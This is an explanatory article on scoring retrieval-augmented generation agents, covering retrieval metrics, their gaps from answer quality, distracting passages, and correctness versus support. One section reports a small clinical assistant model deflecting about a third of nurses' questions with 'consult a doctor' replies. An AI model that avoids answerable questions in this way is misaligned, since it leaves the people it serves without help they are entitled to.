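# Evaluating retrieval-augmented generation agents from question to outcome

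## What a retrieval-augmented agent does and how its retrieval is scored

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using documents fetched for that question as well as what it learned in training. The term dates from 2020. A model's training data ends at a fixed date and usually excludes an organisation's internal files. The document collection that the model searches, called the corpus, can change every day without anyone retraining the model. A RAG agent, a later development, is a language model that decides what to search for, how often, and when to answer or act.

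Developers usually score the search with measures from search engine research. These measures show where the right documents rank in the results, but not whether the person asking got a right answer.

Take a housing association, invented for illustration, that has put its policy archive behind such an agent. Three tenants write in:

- **The boiler question.** How much notice must the association give before a boiler inspection? This is a lookup. One document contains the number.
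- **The transfer question.** A tenant who is behind on rent wants to move to another flat. What must happen first, and in what order? This needs a plan, and the steps lie across four documents: the transfers policy, the rent arrears procedure, the checklist for inspecting the old flat, and the rules of the panel that allocates flats.
- **The gas question.** A tenant smells gas and asks whether to wait for the inspection. The archive has an emergency page, but the right outcome is more than a quotation from it. The agent should tell the tenant not to wait and pass the case to a person at once, which is called escalation.

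Staff have labelled in advance the documents each question needs, which are called its gold documents. The boiler and gas questions have one each, and the transfer question has four.

### From question to answer

Long documents make clumsy search results, so the system splits them into chunks before anyone asks a question. The simplest method uses chunks of a fixed length, with some overlap between neighbours. It is fast and predictable, but it cuts through the middle of a thought, as Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*. In the housing archive, such a cut could leave "tenants in arrears may not transfer" in one chunk and "unless they have kept to a repayment plan" in the next.

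The system then builds an index so that it can search the chunks. Sparse retrieval matches exact terms, often with a formula called BM25. It does well on rare strings such as form numbers and surnames, but badly on paraphrases. Dense retrieval uses a neural network to turn each chunk, and later each question, into a list of numbers called an embedding. It returns the chunks whose embeddings are closest to the question's. A tenant who asks about "moving while I owe rent" can then find a document that uses the words "transfer" and "arrears" instead. Many systems run both searches and merge the rankings, because one search often finds relevant chunks that the other misses.

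A reranker, a slower and more exact model, may reorder the top candidates. The system then copies the best chunks into the language model's prompt beside the question, and the model writes its answer. In *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG*, for example, Jonah, Akinseloyin and colleagues (2026) cut text into windows of 500 characters with 50 characters of overlap, retrieved the three best chunks, and told the model to answer only from those chunks or decline to answer.

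The agent has to retrieve enough chunks to include everything it needs to answer the question. But retrieving too many crowds the prompt with marginal passages and makes the answer worse, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026).

### When the model chooses its own searches

An agent can repair a badly worded first query, but the sequence above cannot, because its designer has fixed every step. Tang and colleagues distinguish a pipeline from an agent by who decides the control flow. Under their definition, a program that splits every question into parts and searches once for each part is still a pipeline despite the repeated searches, because its designer wrote the schedule. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction, with the agent controlling when, what and how to retrieve.

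*Agentic-R* (2026), a paper on training search tools for agents, describes the usual loop. In each turn, the model writes out its reasoning about what information it still lacks, then writes a query. The search tool returns passages, which go into the model's context for the next turn. Once the model judges that it has enough information, it stops searching and answers. The agent's trajectory is the recorded sequence of searches, readings, tool calls and messages.

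On the transfer question, a good trajectory might start with a search for "transfer" and "arrears". This returns the transfers policy, which mentions a repayment agreement, so the agent searches for the terms of repayment agreements. The document it finds refers to an inspection of the old flat, so the agent searches for that next. A designer could not have written this third query in advance, because its wording depends on what the second one returned.

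This freedom can improve accuracy. Roitman reports that Search-R1, a model with seven billion parameters trained to search in the middle of its reasoning, beat single-search RAG by 15 to 20% in accuracy on benchmarks of general-knowledge questions. Searching more also takes longer. Tang and colleagues cite figures from Adaptive-RAG, a system that sorts questions by difficulty, showing that answering took 0.35 seconds without retrieval, 3.08 with one search and 27.18 with several rounds. On questions that needed only one search, the several-round method took about nine times as long and gave slightly worse answers, so using it on the boiler question would waste time.

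Unlike a fixed sequence, an agent can also fail by stopping too early. If it reads two of the four transfer documents and decides that is enough, the tenant gets a fluent plan with steps missing.

### The measures and their formulas

Scoring a search requires a test collection: a fixed corpus, a set of questions, and labels marking which documents are relevant to each question. Most of the labour goes into the labels. For a collection on Chinese commercial law, Li, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Legal-DC*, had a language model draft 4,800 question-and-answer pairs from 480 legal documents. Annotators discarded 1,680 of the drafts and marked the exact clause behind each answer they kept. A second group checked their work, and the final collection had 2,475 questions.

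Write *G* for the set of gold documents of one question and *R<sub>k</sub>* for the first *k* results of the search. Precision@k is the share of those results that are gold, and recall@k is the share of the gold documents found among them:

$$\text{precision@}k = \frac{|R_k \cap G|}{k} \qquad\qquad \text{recall@}k = \frac{|R_k \cap G|}{|G|}$$

Precision falls when the list contains many irrelevant documents, and recall falls when it lacks something needed. Recall is the more natural choice for RAG because a model cannot use a document that never reached its prompt. But recall is hard to measure in practice, because its denominator is the number of all relevant documents in the corpus. Schwartz, Vasilyev and Sawaya (2025) observe in *How important is Recall for Measuring Retrieval Quality?* that this number is usually unknown for large and changing collections. If the housing archive holds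 a forgotten leaflet that repeats the transfer rules, a search that returns the leaflet gets no credit for it.

Hit rate@k is cruder. A question counts as 1 if at least one gold document appears in the first *k* results, and as 0 otherwise:

$$\text{hit@}k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |R_k \cap G| \geq 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For precision, recall and hit rate alike, the figure for a whole test set is the average over its questions. None of the three depends on the order of the results within the first *k*. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) does. With *N* questions, and *r<sub>q</sub>* for the rank of the first gold document for question *q*,

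$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_q}$$

A question scores 1 if its first gold document is at rank 1, 1/2 if it is at rank 2, and 1/5 if it is at rank 5. It scores 0 if no gold document is in the list.

MRR began as a score for answers. In 1999 the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations run by the US standards agency NIST, added a track for systems that return answers instead of lists of documents. According to TREC's *Question Answering Track*, each system received 200 short factual questions and returned up to five ranked responses to each, none longer than 250 bytes. TREC's *QA Track Scoring Metric* defines the score for a question as the reciprocal of the rank of the first correct response. RAG papers apply the same formula to documents, so anything ranked below the first gold document has no effect on the score. This carries over the assumption that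 one good item is enough, which suited short factual questions.

MRR gives partial credit when the gold document ranks below first, so *Benchmarking Google Embeddings 2 against Open-Source Models for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* (2026) is imprecise in describing it as a measure of top-1 precision. A search that always ranked the gold document second would have a top-1 precision of zero and an MRR of 0.5.

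Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) takes in every relevant result and its position. It goes back to Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002), in *Cumulated gain-based indicators of IR performance*, who wanted to use graded labels, so that a highly relevant document could count for more than a marginal one. Each result contributes its grade *rel<sub>i</sub>*, discounted by its rank *i*, and the sum is then divided by the sum for an ideal ordering (IDCG):

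$$\text{DCG@}k = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{rel_i}{\log_2(i+1)} \qquad\qquad \text{nDCG@}k = \frac{\text{DCG@}k}{\text{IDCG@}k}$$

Some papers, including *Agentic Hybrid RAG for Evidence-Grounded Muon Collider Analysis* (2026), use 2<sup>rel</sup> − 1 in the numerator instead of the grade. The two versions agree for yes-or-no labels but differ for graded ones, since a document of grade 2 counts as 2 when the grade is used directly and 3 under the other formula.

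The discount is based on how people read search results. *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* (2025) explains that people are less likely to look at results further down a page, so a relevant document at rank 9 is worth less to them. A language model receives all the chunks in its prompt at once, so it is far from clear that the same discount fits. The next section covers how badly retrieval scores can mislead about answers.

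### Two measures under the name "recall"

Several current papers use "recall" to mean hit rate, so readers should check the formula before comparing published figures. In *GEMS-RAG* (2026), a paper on engineering standards, a question gets full credit under "Recall at 5" when at least one relevant chunk appears in the first five results. Li and colleagues likewise define Recall@K as the proportion of questions for which the search returned the target content. *RAGalyst* (2025) describes its metric as "Recall@K, also referred to as Hit Rate@K". Roitman and the Google embeddings benchmark instead define recall as the share of relevant documents found, and the muon collider paper uses the separate name Hit@k for hit rate.

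Confusing recall with hit rate is harmless when every question has exactly one gold document, because the two are then equal. It matters when a question needs several. For example, a search that finds one of four gold documents has a recall of 0.25 but a hit rate of 1.

Jonah and colleagues also define "Recall@k" as a hit rate, so they add a stricter measure, completeness, which is the share of questions for which the search returned every gold source. They tested it on questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark built on Wikipedia, using a type in which one article leads to a second and the answer needs both. Their basic system retrieved both articles for only 22% of these questions.

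The unit of text that counts as a correct retrieval can also vary. In one of Jonah and colleagues' corpora, the gold source is a whole scientific paper, so any chunk from the right paper counts as correct, even if the sentence that matters is in another chunk. The *Legal-DC* annotators labeled single clauses, which makes the test harder even though the metric has the same name.

### The scores for the housing association

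Suppose the agent runs one search per question, in the tenant's own words, reads the first five results, and answers.

| Question | Gold documents | Found at ranks | Precision@5 | Recall@5 | Hit@5 | Reciprocal rank | nDCG@5 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Right |
| Transfer | 4 | 1 and 4 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.56 | Wrong |
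| Gas | 1 | 2 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 | Wrong |
| **Average** | | | **0.27** | **0.83** | **1.00** | **0.83** | **0.73** | **1 of 3** |

Only the boiler question ended well, although an MRR of 0.83, a recall@5 of 0.83 and a hit rate@5 of 1.0 would look healthy in most reports. If the association followed the looser usage, it would report a "recall" of 100%. For the transfer question, the search missed the inspection checklist and the panel rules, and the agent gave the tenant a plan without either step. For the gas question, the search ranked the inspection timetable first and the emergency page second. The agent had both in its prompt but replied with the date of the next inspection.

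The transfer question has a perfect reciprocal rank because a gold document came first in its results. The gas question has perfect recall, but its failure is the dangerous one. Precision is low throughout mainly because the list has five places, so a question with a single gold document cannot score above 0.20, however good the retrieval is.

The nDCG figure for the transfer question also depends on how the ideal list is built. The score is 0.56 when the ideal list contains all four gold documents. Schwartz and colleagues count nDCG among the measures that do not require the total number of relevant documents, which holds if the ideal list only reorders what the search returned. Calculated that way, the transfer question scores 0.88, and the two missing documents do not lower the score.

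All of these formulas also assume one query and one ranked list. An agent that searches six times produces six lists, and an evaluator has to decide whether to score each list separately or pool the results. Recall is still meaningful for pooled results, though it favours agents that search a lot. MRR means little in that case because the pool has no single order. *SoK* (2026), an overview of agentic RAG, finds that evaluation still relies largely on methods taken from older retrieval and text-generation tasks.

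Staff could read the answers to three questions and mark the last column of the table themselves, but for thousands of questions, evaluators mostly use a grader model. This grader, often called an LLM judge, is a language model that scores each answer against a reference answer or a written rubric. Li and colleagues gave theirs the question, the retrieved documents, the system's answer and the reference answer. It scored relevance, accuracy, completeness and fluency separately, and they added the scores up to a total out of 100. They switched off random sampling so that the same answer would get the same score each time. Repeatable scores can still be wrong, so they have to be checked against people's. Jonah and colleagues took a different precaution and picked graders from outside the model families under test.

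## Why a good retrieval score does not guarantee a correct answer

The housing association's search had an average recall@5 of 0.83, but two of the three tenants got wrong answers. Suppose the association installs a better search tool, which puts all four transfer documents in the first five results. Average recall@5 is now 1.0. For the answers to be right as well, four more things have to be true:

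1. The labelled documents are what the answer needs.
2. What the search retrieves reaches the model.
3. The model uses what it reads.
4. One ranked list describes the search.

Researchers have found exceptions to all four. There is also good evidence from one benchmark that better retrieval can produce much better answers.

### Whether the labelled documents are what the answer needs

A recall score depends on how the documents are labelled, and *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) was labelled with particular care. The benchmark has 830 research questions, whose answers are short but hard to find, and a fixed corpus of 100,195 web documents. Fourteen students spent over 400 hours checking that the labelled documents supported every clue in each question. If a question describes a person by five characteristics, the documents have to establish all five.

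For each question, the students marked an average of 6.1 documents that supported some part of the reasoning and 2.9 that contained the final answer. Chen and colleagues call only the answer documents gold, though an agent may need the others to confirm that it has the right person. The score depends on which set is counted. When the full question was used as a single query, their best search tool found 18.5% of the answer documents in its first five results, but 14.5% of all the supporting documents.

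Relevance labels can also become incomplete as a corpus grows. Chen and colleagues added millions of unlabelled web pages, bringing the total to 9.8 million documents, and recall@5 for the supporting documents fell from 14.5% to 11.6%. Standard scoring treats every unlabelled document as irrelevant, so this drop doesn't show whether the new pages displaced useful evidence or supplied it in another form. However, the accuracy of an agent using the open model Qwen3-32B also fell, from 10.36% to 7.11%, which suggests that the new pages did not make up for the evidence they displaced.

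Comparing a question's embedding with every chunk in a large corpus is slow, so many systems use approximate nearest neighbour (ANN) search, which examines only some of the chunks and misses a few of the closest. In ANN research, "recall" is the share of the true *k* nearest chunks that the search returned. The labels come from comparing embeddings rather than from people, so a chunk counts if its embedding is close enough to the question's, whether or not it helps to answer the question.

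*ANN Search* (Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis, 2026) tested how much answers suffer when this kind of recall falls. Llama 3.1 8B received ten passages per question. At a recall of 1.0, these were the ten nearest; at 0.4, six were replaced with the next nearest, starting from rank 11. The answer scores barely changed. On 200 HotpotQA questions, the average grade from a language model stayed between 9.13 and 9.19 out of 10, and BERTScore, a measure of text similarity, stayed between 0.75 and 0.76. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, the grade stayed between 8.66 and 8.73.

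The replacement passages were only slightly worse matches, and the prompt may always have contained a passage with the answer. Recall measured against human labels could therefore have stayed the same. The experiment can help engineers decide how much search accuracy to trade for speed, but it does not show that an agent does not need its gold documents.

The similarity scores also probably could not have detected wrong answers. BERTScore matches the words of an answer to those of the reference by comparing their embeddings. The other similarity measure that Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis used compares one embedding for each whole text. If the housing association's rule is 48 hours' notice and the agent writes 24, nearly every word still matches, and both scores would probably be high. *A-VERT* (2025) likewise notes that methods that compare an answer only with a correct reference can pass a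 wrong answer that resembles it. BERTScore also has no natural pass mark. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) set one at 0.8 because that agreed best with its human raters. An average of 0.75 on another dataset, calculated with another embedding model, does not show how many answers were right.

The language-model grader could have caught a wrong number, but the average grade doesn't show how many answers were wrong unless we know how many points each error lost. If a wrong answer lost eight points, a difference of 0.06 in the average would amount to one or two answers in 200. If it lost half a point, the same difference could be 24 answers. The grader may have been lenient, since a small model averaged above 9 on questions that need two documents. A count of right answers at each level of recall would have removed this uncertainty.

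### Whether what the search retrieves reaches the model

Evaluators compute recall on the search results, but the model receives only what the system copies into its prompt. The system may first cut, drop or compress passages to fit a length limit. *Recall Is Not Enough* (Bala, 2026) proposes a measure for this step called answer-in-context. It is 1 if an accepted answer appears as an unbroken run of words in the text the model receives, ignoring differences such as capitalisation, and 0 otherwise.

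Bala's main experiment used 500 HotpotQA questions, a model with three billion parameters, and a budget of 160 tokens, or roughly 120 words. It compared several methods of packing the same retrieved passages into that budget. Bala scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures the overlap between the words of the answer and those of the reference, penalizing both missing and extra words.

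Even when all the gold documents were in the first five results, the answer was missing from the prompt after packing in 27% of cases. The average F1 was 0.61 when the prompt still contained the answer and 0.20 when it did not. Responses exactly matched the reference 50% and 11% of the time, respectively.

Across all cases, recall@5 explained 8.5% of the variation in F1. Adding answer-in-context raised this to 25.7%. The gain was larger on two other benchmarks whose questions need several documents: 23 percentage points on MuSiQue and 27 on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

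Those are correlations, so Bala also changed the packing and measured the effect. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, one method raised the coverage of gold documents in the prompt by 0.054, but neither answer-in-context nor F1 rose. The extra documents mostly linked one fact to another, and the answer was usually in a document that the simpler method had already included. On HotpotQA, Bala tried LLMLingua-2, a tool that shortens text by deleting words. Compared with Bala's own packing method, it lowered answer-in-context by 0.243 and F1 from 0.451 to 0.326.

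One objection to answer-in-context is that it is nearly circular. F1 is higher when the model produces a certain string, and answer-in-context records whether that string was in the prompt. A model that copies its answers from the prompt can hardly score well without it. Bala replies that answer-in-context is not just a restatement of recall, since the two correlate at only 0.41 on HotpotQA, which is true but does not address the circularity. A better reply is that the model often failed even with the answer in its prompt, as the F1 of 0.61 shows. Still, a measure built from the reference answer was bound to predict F1 better than one built from document labels, so the extra explained variation is weaker evidence for the measure than it seems.

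The 27% is harder to dismiss because it is a count of failures, not a correlation. Bala acknowledges that it is somewhat too high because some prompts contained the answer in different words. Long answers rarely appear word for word in any document, so for these Bala uses the share of the answer's words that occur close together in the prompt. On ExpertQA, where the strict word-for-word measure was 0 for every question, this looser measure had a correlation of 0.32 with F1.

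Bala tried very tight budgets, from 96 to 224 tokens, and current models can read far more than that. But long documents cause the same problem under larger budgets. The documents in *BrowseComp-Plus* average 5,179 words, and Chen and colleagues showed their agents only the first 512 tokens of each search result. For 13.5% of the questions, none of the answer documents had the answer in those 512 tokens, but retrieving those documents still counted toward recall.

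Giving GPT-4.1 a tool to open whole documents raised its accuracy from 35.42% to 43.61%. The model opened fewer than two documents per question. It also searched slightly more often, so reading whole documents may not account for the entire gain. Qwen3-32B opened about one document for every four questions, and its accuracy rose by 1.3 points.

### Whether the model uses what it reads

*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) presents an assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar that runs offline on an Android device. The assistant searches 87 clinical guideline documents and gives the three best passages to a four-billion-parameter model. Ren tested it on 312 primary-care cases from Kenya, written by nurses. The main score was key-fact recall, the share of facts in the reference answer that the model's answer states, with half credit for a partial mention.

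Ren replaced the system's dense retriever with a better one and changed nothing else. The share of retrieved passages that were relevant rose from 0.270 to 0.396, but key-fact recall stayed at about 0.125, below the 0.178 measured with no retrieval.

The prompt was one possible reason. Under the original wording, the model avoided about a third of the questions by telling the nurse to consult a doctor, and no passage can improve an answer of that kind. Ren wrote a new prompt that cut such replies to about 3% and ran the comparison again:

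| Set-up | Key-fact recall, original prompt | Key-fact recall, new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 0.178 | 0.328 |
| Older retriever | 0.125 | 0.268 |
| Better retriever | 0.126 | 0.279 |

All the scores rose, but the model still did best without documents.

Ren concludes that the weak point is how the small model uses its context, but the results for larger models suggest that this is not the whole explanation. On HealthBench, a medical test marked against rubrics written by physicians, adding retrieval lowered the four-billion-parameter model's score by 0.01 and a 33-billion-parameter model's score by 0.10. The second loss is large, since the best models in Ren's size comparison scored only about 0.27 without retrieval. Perhaps the larger models had already learned the relevant medicine, and mediocre passages led them to rely on it less. On the Kenyan cases, the retrieved passages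 had an average relevance grade of only 2.13 out of 6.

If so, the result should not carry over to every archive. Medical knowledge is all over the public web, so a model can learn much of it in training. But an agent without documents would have to guess a housing association's rules for tenants in arrears, because those are not widely published.

Ren's second experiment added rerankers trained on 158,993 graded pairs of questions and passages. They raised precision from 0.485 to between 0.72 and 0.79 on a retrieval benchmark built from the same guidelines, but the improvement did not transfer to the nurses' questions in the Kenyan cases. Precision there was between 0.24 and 0.28, about where it started, and key-fact recall stayed at 0.12. Ren counts this as another case of better retrieval failing to improve answers, but retrieval had not improved on these cases. The result is a good reason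 to test a search tool on questions from its real users, but it provides little evidence about how a model handles better passages.

These averages also don't show the individual questions where retrieval determined the answer. Ren describes two queries about the same pregnant patient, one with "severe nausea" and the other with the clinical term "hyperemesis gravidarum". The first retrieved a section on treatment, and the answer named specific drugs and tests. The second retrieved the definition section of the same source and a student exercise, and the answer said only that the patient would get an antiemetic, without naming one. If whole documents had been labeled for relevance, both searches would have counted as hits.

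It would help to know in advance when retrieval will improve an answer. On 300 questions with a different small model, Ren calculated that skipping retrieval wherever it hurt would have raised key-fact recall from 0.297 to 0.354. But the similarity between question and passages was no better than chance at distinguishing the questions that retrieval helped from those it harmed.

### Passages that distract

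The agent gave the tenant who smelled gas the date of the next inspection because its prompt contained both the emergency page and the inspection timetable. The timetable is a distracting passage, meaning one that is close to the question's subject but does not answer it. Such passages don't affect recall, and they lower precision only as much as an unrelated passage about bin collection would.

*The Distracting Effect* (2025) offers a way to tell them apart. The researchers give a model the question and one irrelevant passage, with the option of declining to answer. Since the passage does not contain the answer, the model should decline. The distracting effect of passage *p* for question *q* is the probability that it does not:

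$$DE_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{no response} \mid q, p)$$

*Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* reports an experiment in which six models each received one relevant passage and four irrelevant ones. The irrelevant passages had a distracting effect below 0.2 in one condition and above 0.8 in the other. Both conditions get the same score on standard retrieval measures, but accuracy was between 5 and 9 percentage points lower with the strong distractors. Even Llama with 70 billion parameters fell from 90.3% to 83.5%.

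A better retriever can make this worse. *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* cites earlier work which found that the irrelevant passages returned by strong retrievers are more distracting than those returned by weak ones. That makes sense, because a strong retriever's mistakes are close to the subject, while passages unrelated to the question do little harm.

Sorting more strictly by relevance may not help either. LeVine and Varjavand (2025), in *Relevance Isn't All You Need*, tested two rerankers that ranked passages only by relevance, with GPT-4o writing the answers. Both raised the share of relevant passages but made the answers less similar to the reference answers than they were with no reranker. A reranker that also used depth, diversity, clarity, authority and recency improved both measures. The test had just 107 questions, all about AI papers and drafted with GPT-4,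 which also graded the passages and the answers. LeVine and Varjavand ran each method ten times, which measures the model's randomness but cannot show whether other questions would give the same result.

### Measures that weigh usefulness and harm

*Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* also proposes a replacement for the standard measures. It gives each passage a usefulness score between −1 and 1:

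$$u(q,p) = R(q,p)\,\bigl(1 - P(\text{no response} \mid q,p)\bigr)$$

*R* is 1 if the passage contains the answer and −1 if it does not. A relevant passage scores well if the model is willing to answer from it. An irrelevant passage scores badly for the same reason. The measure for a whole list of *k* passages, called Utility and Distraction-aware Cumulative Gain (UDCG), combines help and harm. Write *H* for the sum of the positive scores divided by *k*, and *D* for the sum of the negative scores divided by *k*. Then

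$$\text{UDCG} = \sigma(H + \gamma D), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

UDCG uses a γ of 1/3, so harm counts a third as much as help. With that value, scores can only range from about 0.42 to 0.73, so they can be used to rank lists but not read as percentages.

The UDCG formula does not discount passages by rank. In a controlled test, Qwen 7B did best when the relevant passage was near the start or end of the prompt and worst when it was in the middle, whereas nDCG and MRR fall steadily as the passage moves down. With ordinary search results, however, a version of UDCG that learned a separate weight for each position did hardly any better than the simple one.

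To test UDCG, the researchers drew ten sets of five passages for each question and had a model answer from each set. They checked how closely each retrieval measure's ranking of the sets matched a ranking by outcome, with right answers first, refusals next and wrong answers last. For Llama 8B on Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries, the rank correlation was 0.510 for MRR, 0.515 for nDCG, 0.546 for precision and 0.611 for UDCG. Averaged over all models and datasets, the correlation for UDCG with learned weights was 36%, or ten points, higher than for nDCG.

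Plain precision achieves much of the new measure's gain over MRR and nDCG, beating both in all 30 combinations of model and dataset. The test also favoured measures based on relevance, because it counted an answer as correct only if the prompt contained a relevant passage.

In another experiment, the researchers picked the best five of 25 passages for each question, first by relevance alone and then by usefulness. Both methods ranked every relevant passage above every irrelevant one, so both were perfect by the usual standards. Llama 70B gave 78.4% right answers and 9.5% wrong ones with the passages chosen by relevance, compared with 80.2% right and 3.0% wrong with those chosen by usefulness. The main effect was that it declined to answer more often when it lacked the evidence.

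UDCG would not fix the housing association's problems, though. In the experiments, a passage counts as relevant only if it contains the information needed to answer the question. No single document contains the whole answer to the transfer question, so all four gold documents would count as irrelevant. If the model tried to answer from one of them, UDCG would treat that document as a distraction. The experiments covered only questions with one specific answer, and questions that need several documents were left to later work.

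For the gas question, suppose the emergency page has a usefulness of 0.9, the inspection timetable has −0.9, and the other three results have 0. UDCG is then 0.53, compared with 0.54 without the timetable. The distraction lowers the score slightly, but the score doesn't account for the fact that this mistake could kill someone.

There is a practical obstacle too. Calculating usefulness requires the model's output probabilities, and commercial services that return only text do not provide them.

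### Whether one ranked list describes the search

A recall@5 measured with the tenant's original words describes at most an agent's first search, and some agents search more than 20 times per question. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen and colleagues measured both the search tools on their own and the agents that used them, and their results show how wide the gap between the two can be. The table compares BM25, which matches exact terms, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the best dense retriever in the test. "Evidence found" is the share of the supporting documents that the agent retrieved across all its searches.

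| Agent | Search tool | Accuracy | Evidence found | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | BM25 | 55.9% | 61.7% | 23.2 |
| GPT-5 | Dense | 70.1% | 79.0% | 21.7 |
| o3 | BM25 | 49.3% | 56.6% | 25.9 |
| o3 | Dense | 63.5% | 73.2% | 24.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | BM25 | 15.5% | 23.0% | 11.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Dense | 36.1% | 50.8% | 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | BM25 | 14.6% | 16.4% | 10.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | Dense | 35.4% | 36.9% | 8.7 |
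| Qwen3-32B | BM25 | 3.5% | 3.1% | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | Dense | 10.4% | 7.8% | 0.9 |

When BM25 searched once with the full question, its recall@5 was 1.2%, which would normally rule it out. But GPT-5 found 61.7% of the evidence with BM25 by writing better queries and searching again. The dense retriever's recall@5 was 14.5%, about 12 times as high, but GPT-5 answered only a quarter more questions correctly with it than with BM25.

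Later work also measures the share of evidence an agent finds over the whole search. *Self-Evolving Search Index* (2026), for example, reports this share alongside accuracy and the number of searches. It better describes what an agent had available, but it still does not predict which agent will answer best. With the dense retriever, Claude Opus 4 found 50.8% of the evidence and GPT-4.1 found 36.9%, yet their accuracy was almost the same.

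Some agents do not produce ranked lists. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), an agent searches the *BrowseComp-Plus* corpus with terminal tools and no index. MRR and nDCG cannot be used there because they score rankings, but an evaluator can still check which documents the agent opened and whether its answer was right.

### When better retrieval does improve answers

The same table is the best evidence that retrieval quality matters. Every agent was more accurate with the dense retriever. GPT-5 and o3 each gained about 14 percentage points, and GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 more than doubled their accuracy. All the agents except Qwen3-32B, which rarely searched more than once, also needed fewer searches. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the labelled documents, it answered 93.49% of the questions correctly, so most of its failures came from lacking the evidence.

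Three differences may explain why better retrieval helped in *BrowseComp-Plus* but not in MAM-AI. The questions in *BrowseComp-Plus* ask for obscure facts that a model is unlikely to know from training. Each has a short answer that an agent can usually recognise once it has the right documents, whereas a clinical answer may need several facts and some judgement. The difference between the search tools was also much larger in *BrowseComp-Plus*. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which of these mattered most. A private archive is like *BrowseComp-Plus* in that its contents were not in the training data, but many of the questions people ask it will be more like the clinical ones.

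Chen and colleagues' choice of questions also gave retrieval a good chance to affect the answers. They started with 1,266 questions and kept the 830 for which they could collect and verify complete evidence, whereas real users also ask about things that no document covers.

Newer models have overtaken the 2025 models in the table, but the benchmark is still in use. *CORE* (November 2026) uses all 830 questions and adds two related sets. One has 232 questions over 6.1 million Wikipedia articles, and the other applies the *BrowseComp-Plus* questions to a web corpus collected independently of them. Accuracy figures from different papers may not be comparable, because the papers can use different graders. Chen and colleagues graded answers with GPT-4.1, while *Self-Evolving Search Index* used Qwen3-32B.

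### What retrieval scores are good for

Retrieval scores are a quick way to choose between search tools for the same agent. *BrowseComp-Plus* tested Qwen3-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of Search-R1 with five search tools. For both models, the tools ranked in the same order by accuracy as by recall@5. Both models searched fewer than twice per question on average, so recall may predict accuracy less well for agents that rewrite their queries many times. Once the relevance labels exist, recall takes seconds to calculate and needs no generated answers. A team can use it to reject poor settings, then run the whole agent on the few that remain.

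They also show when the problem occurs before the prompt reaches the model. On MuSiQue, Bala's packing method brought no significant gain over filling the prompt in order of relevance. Average recall@5 was 0.506, but the search had found all the gold documents for only 18% of the questions, and rearranging the prompt could not add the documents it had missed.

Sometimes the missing evidence is not in the corpus. Ren pooled the first 20 results from seven retrievers and checked whether any were relevant. For 3.5% of the Kenyan cases, no result was relevant. For another 7.1%, the pool had related material but no passage with complete and specific guidance. Those cases probably need new documents, because none of the seven retrievers found a suitable one.

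For the housing association, recall is most useful on the transfer question. If the agent finishes all its searches with only two of the four documents, and the inspection checklist is one of those missing, rewording its instructions for writing the answer will not add the checklist to the tenant's plan.

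## Scoring the answer: correctness and support from the documents

The agent could write the tenant a bad transfer plan even with all four gold documents in its prompt, so an evaluator has to score the answer as well as the search. Correctness and support need separate judgements. An answer is correct if it agrees with the facts, or with a reference answer used in their place. It is supported if the documents the agent used back up its claims.

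Suppose the housing association gives 48 hours' notice of a boiler inspection. Until last year it gave 24, and nobody has removed the old policy from the archive. The agent's answer to the boiler question could fall into any of four groups:

| | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | "48 hours", citing the current policy | "48 hours", citing the inspection timetable, which gives no notice period |
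| **Wrong** | "24 hours", citing the old policy | "One week", citing the timetable |

A correct but unsupported answer may be a lucky guess, or the model may have learned in training that landlords often give 48 hours. The tenant cannot check the answer, and if the association changes its rule to 72 hours, the agent may still answer 48.

A supported but wrong answer is harder to catch because a careful tenant who opens the cited document will find that it agrees with the agent. This can happen when the document is outdated or the text is incomplete. For example, a chunk of the transfers policy might end before the exception for tenants with a repayment plan. If the agent then tells the tenant that a transfer is impossible, the chunk fully supports that answer. A checker could find the exception by reading the whole transfers policy, but the old notice policy is entirely out of date, so the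 checker would have to compare it with the current rule to find the error. The reference answers also need updating, or the grader will mark the current answer, "48 hours", wrong.

The reply to the tenant who smelled gas is also supported but wrong, since the inspection date came straight from the timetable.

Many benchmarks score correctness or support, but not both. Narita, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared six recent RAG benchmarks in *Overcoming the 'Impracticality' of RAG*. Four scored only the generated answer, and the other two also scored retrieval. None separately scored whether the documents supported the answer.

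### Matching the words of a reference answer

The cheapest measure of correctness is exact match. A program removes differences in capitals, punctuation and articles, then checks whether the answer *a* is identical to any accepted reference *r*:

$$\text{EM} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \text{norm}(a) = \text{norm}(r) \text{ for some accepted } r \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Exact-match scoring suits names, dates, form numbers and multiple-choice answers. But it rejects "two days" when the reference is "48 hours", and it rejects a full sentence that contains the right number.

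Token F1, the word-overlap score that Bala used, gives partial credit and ignores word order:

$$P = \frac{\text{shared words}}{\text{words in answer}} \qquad R = \frac{\text{shared words}}{\text{words in reference}} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

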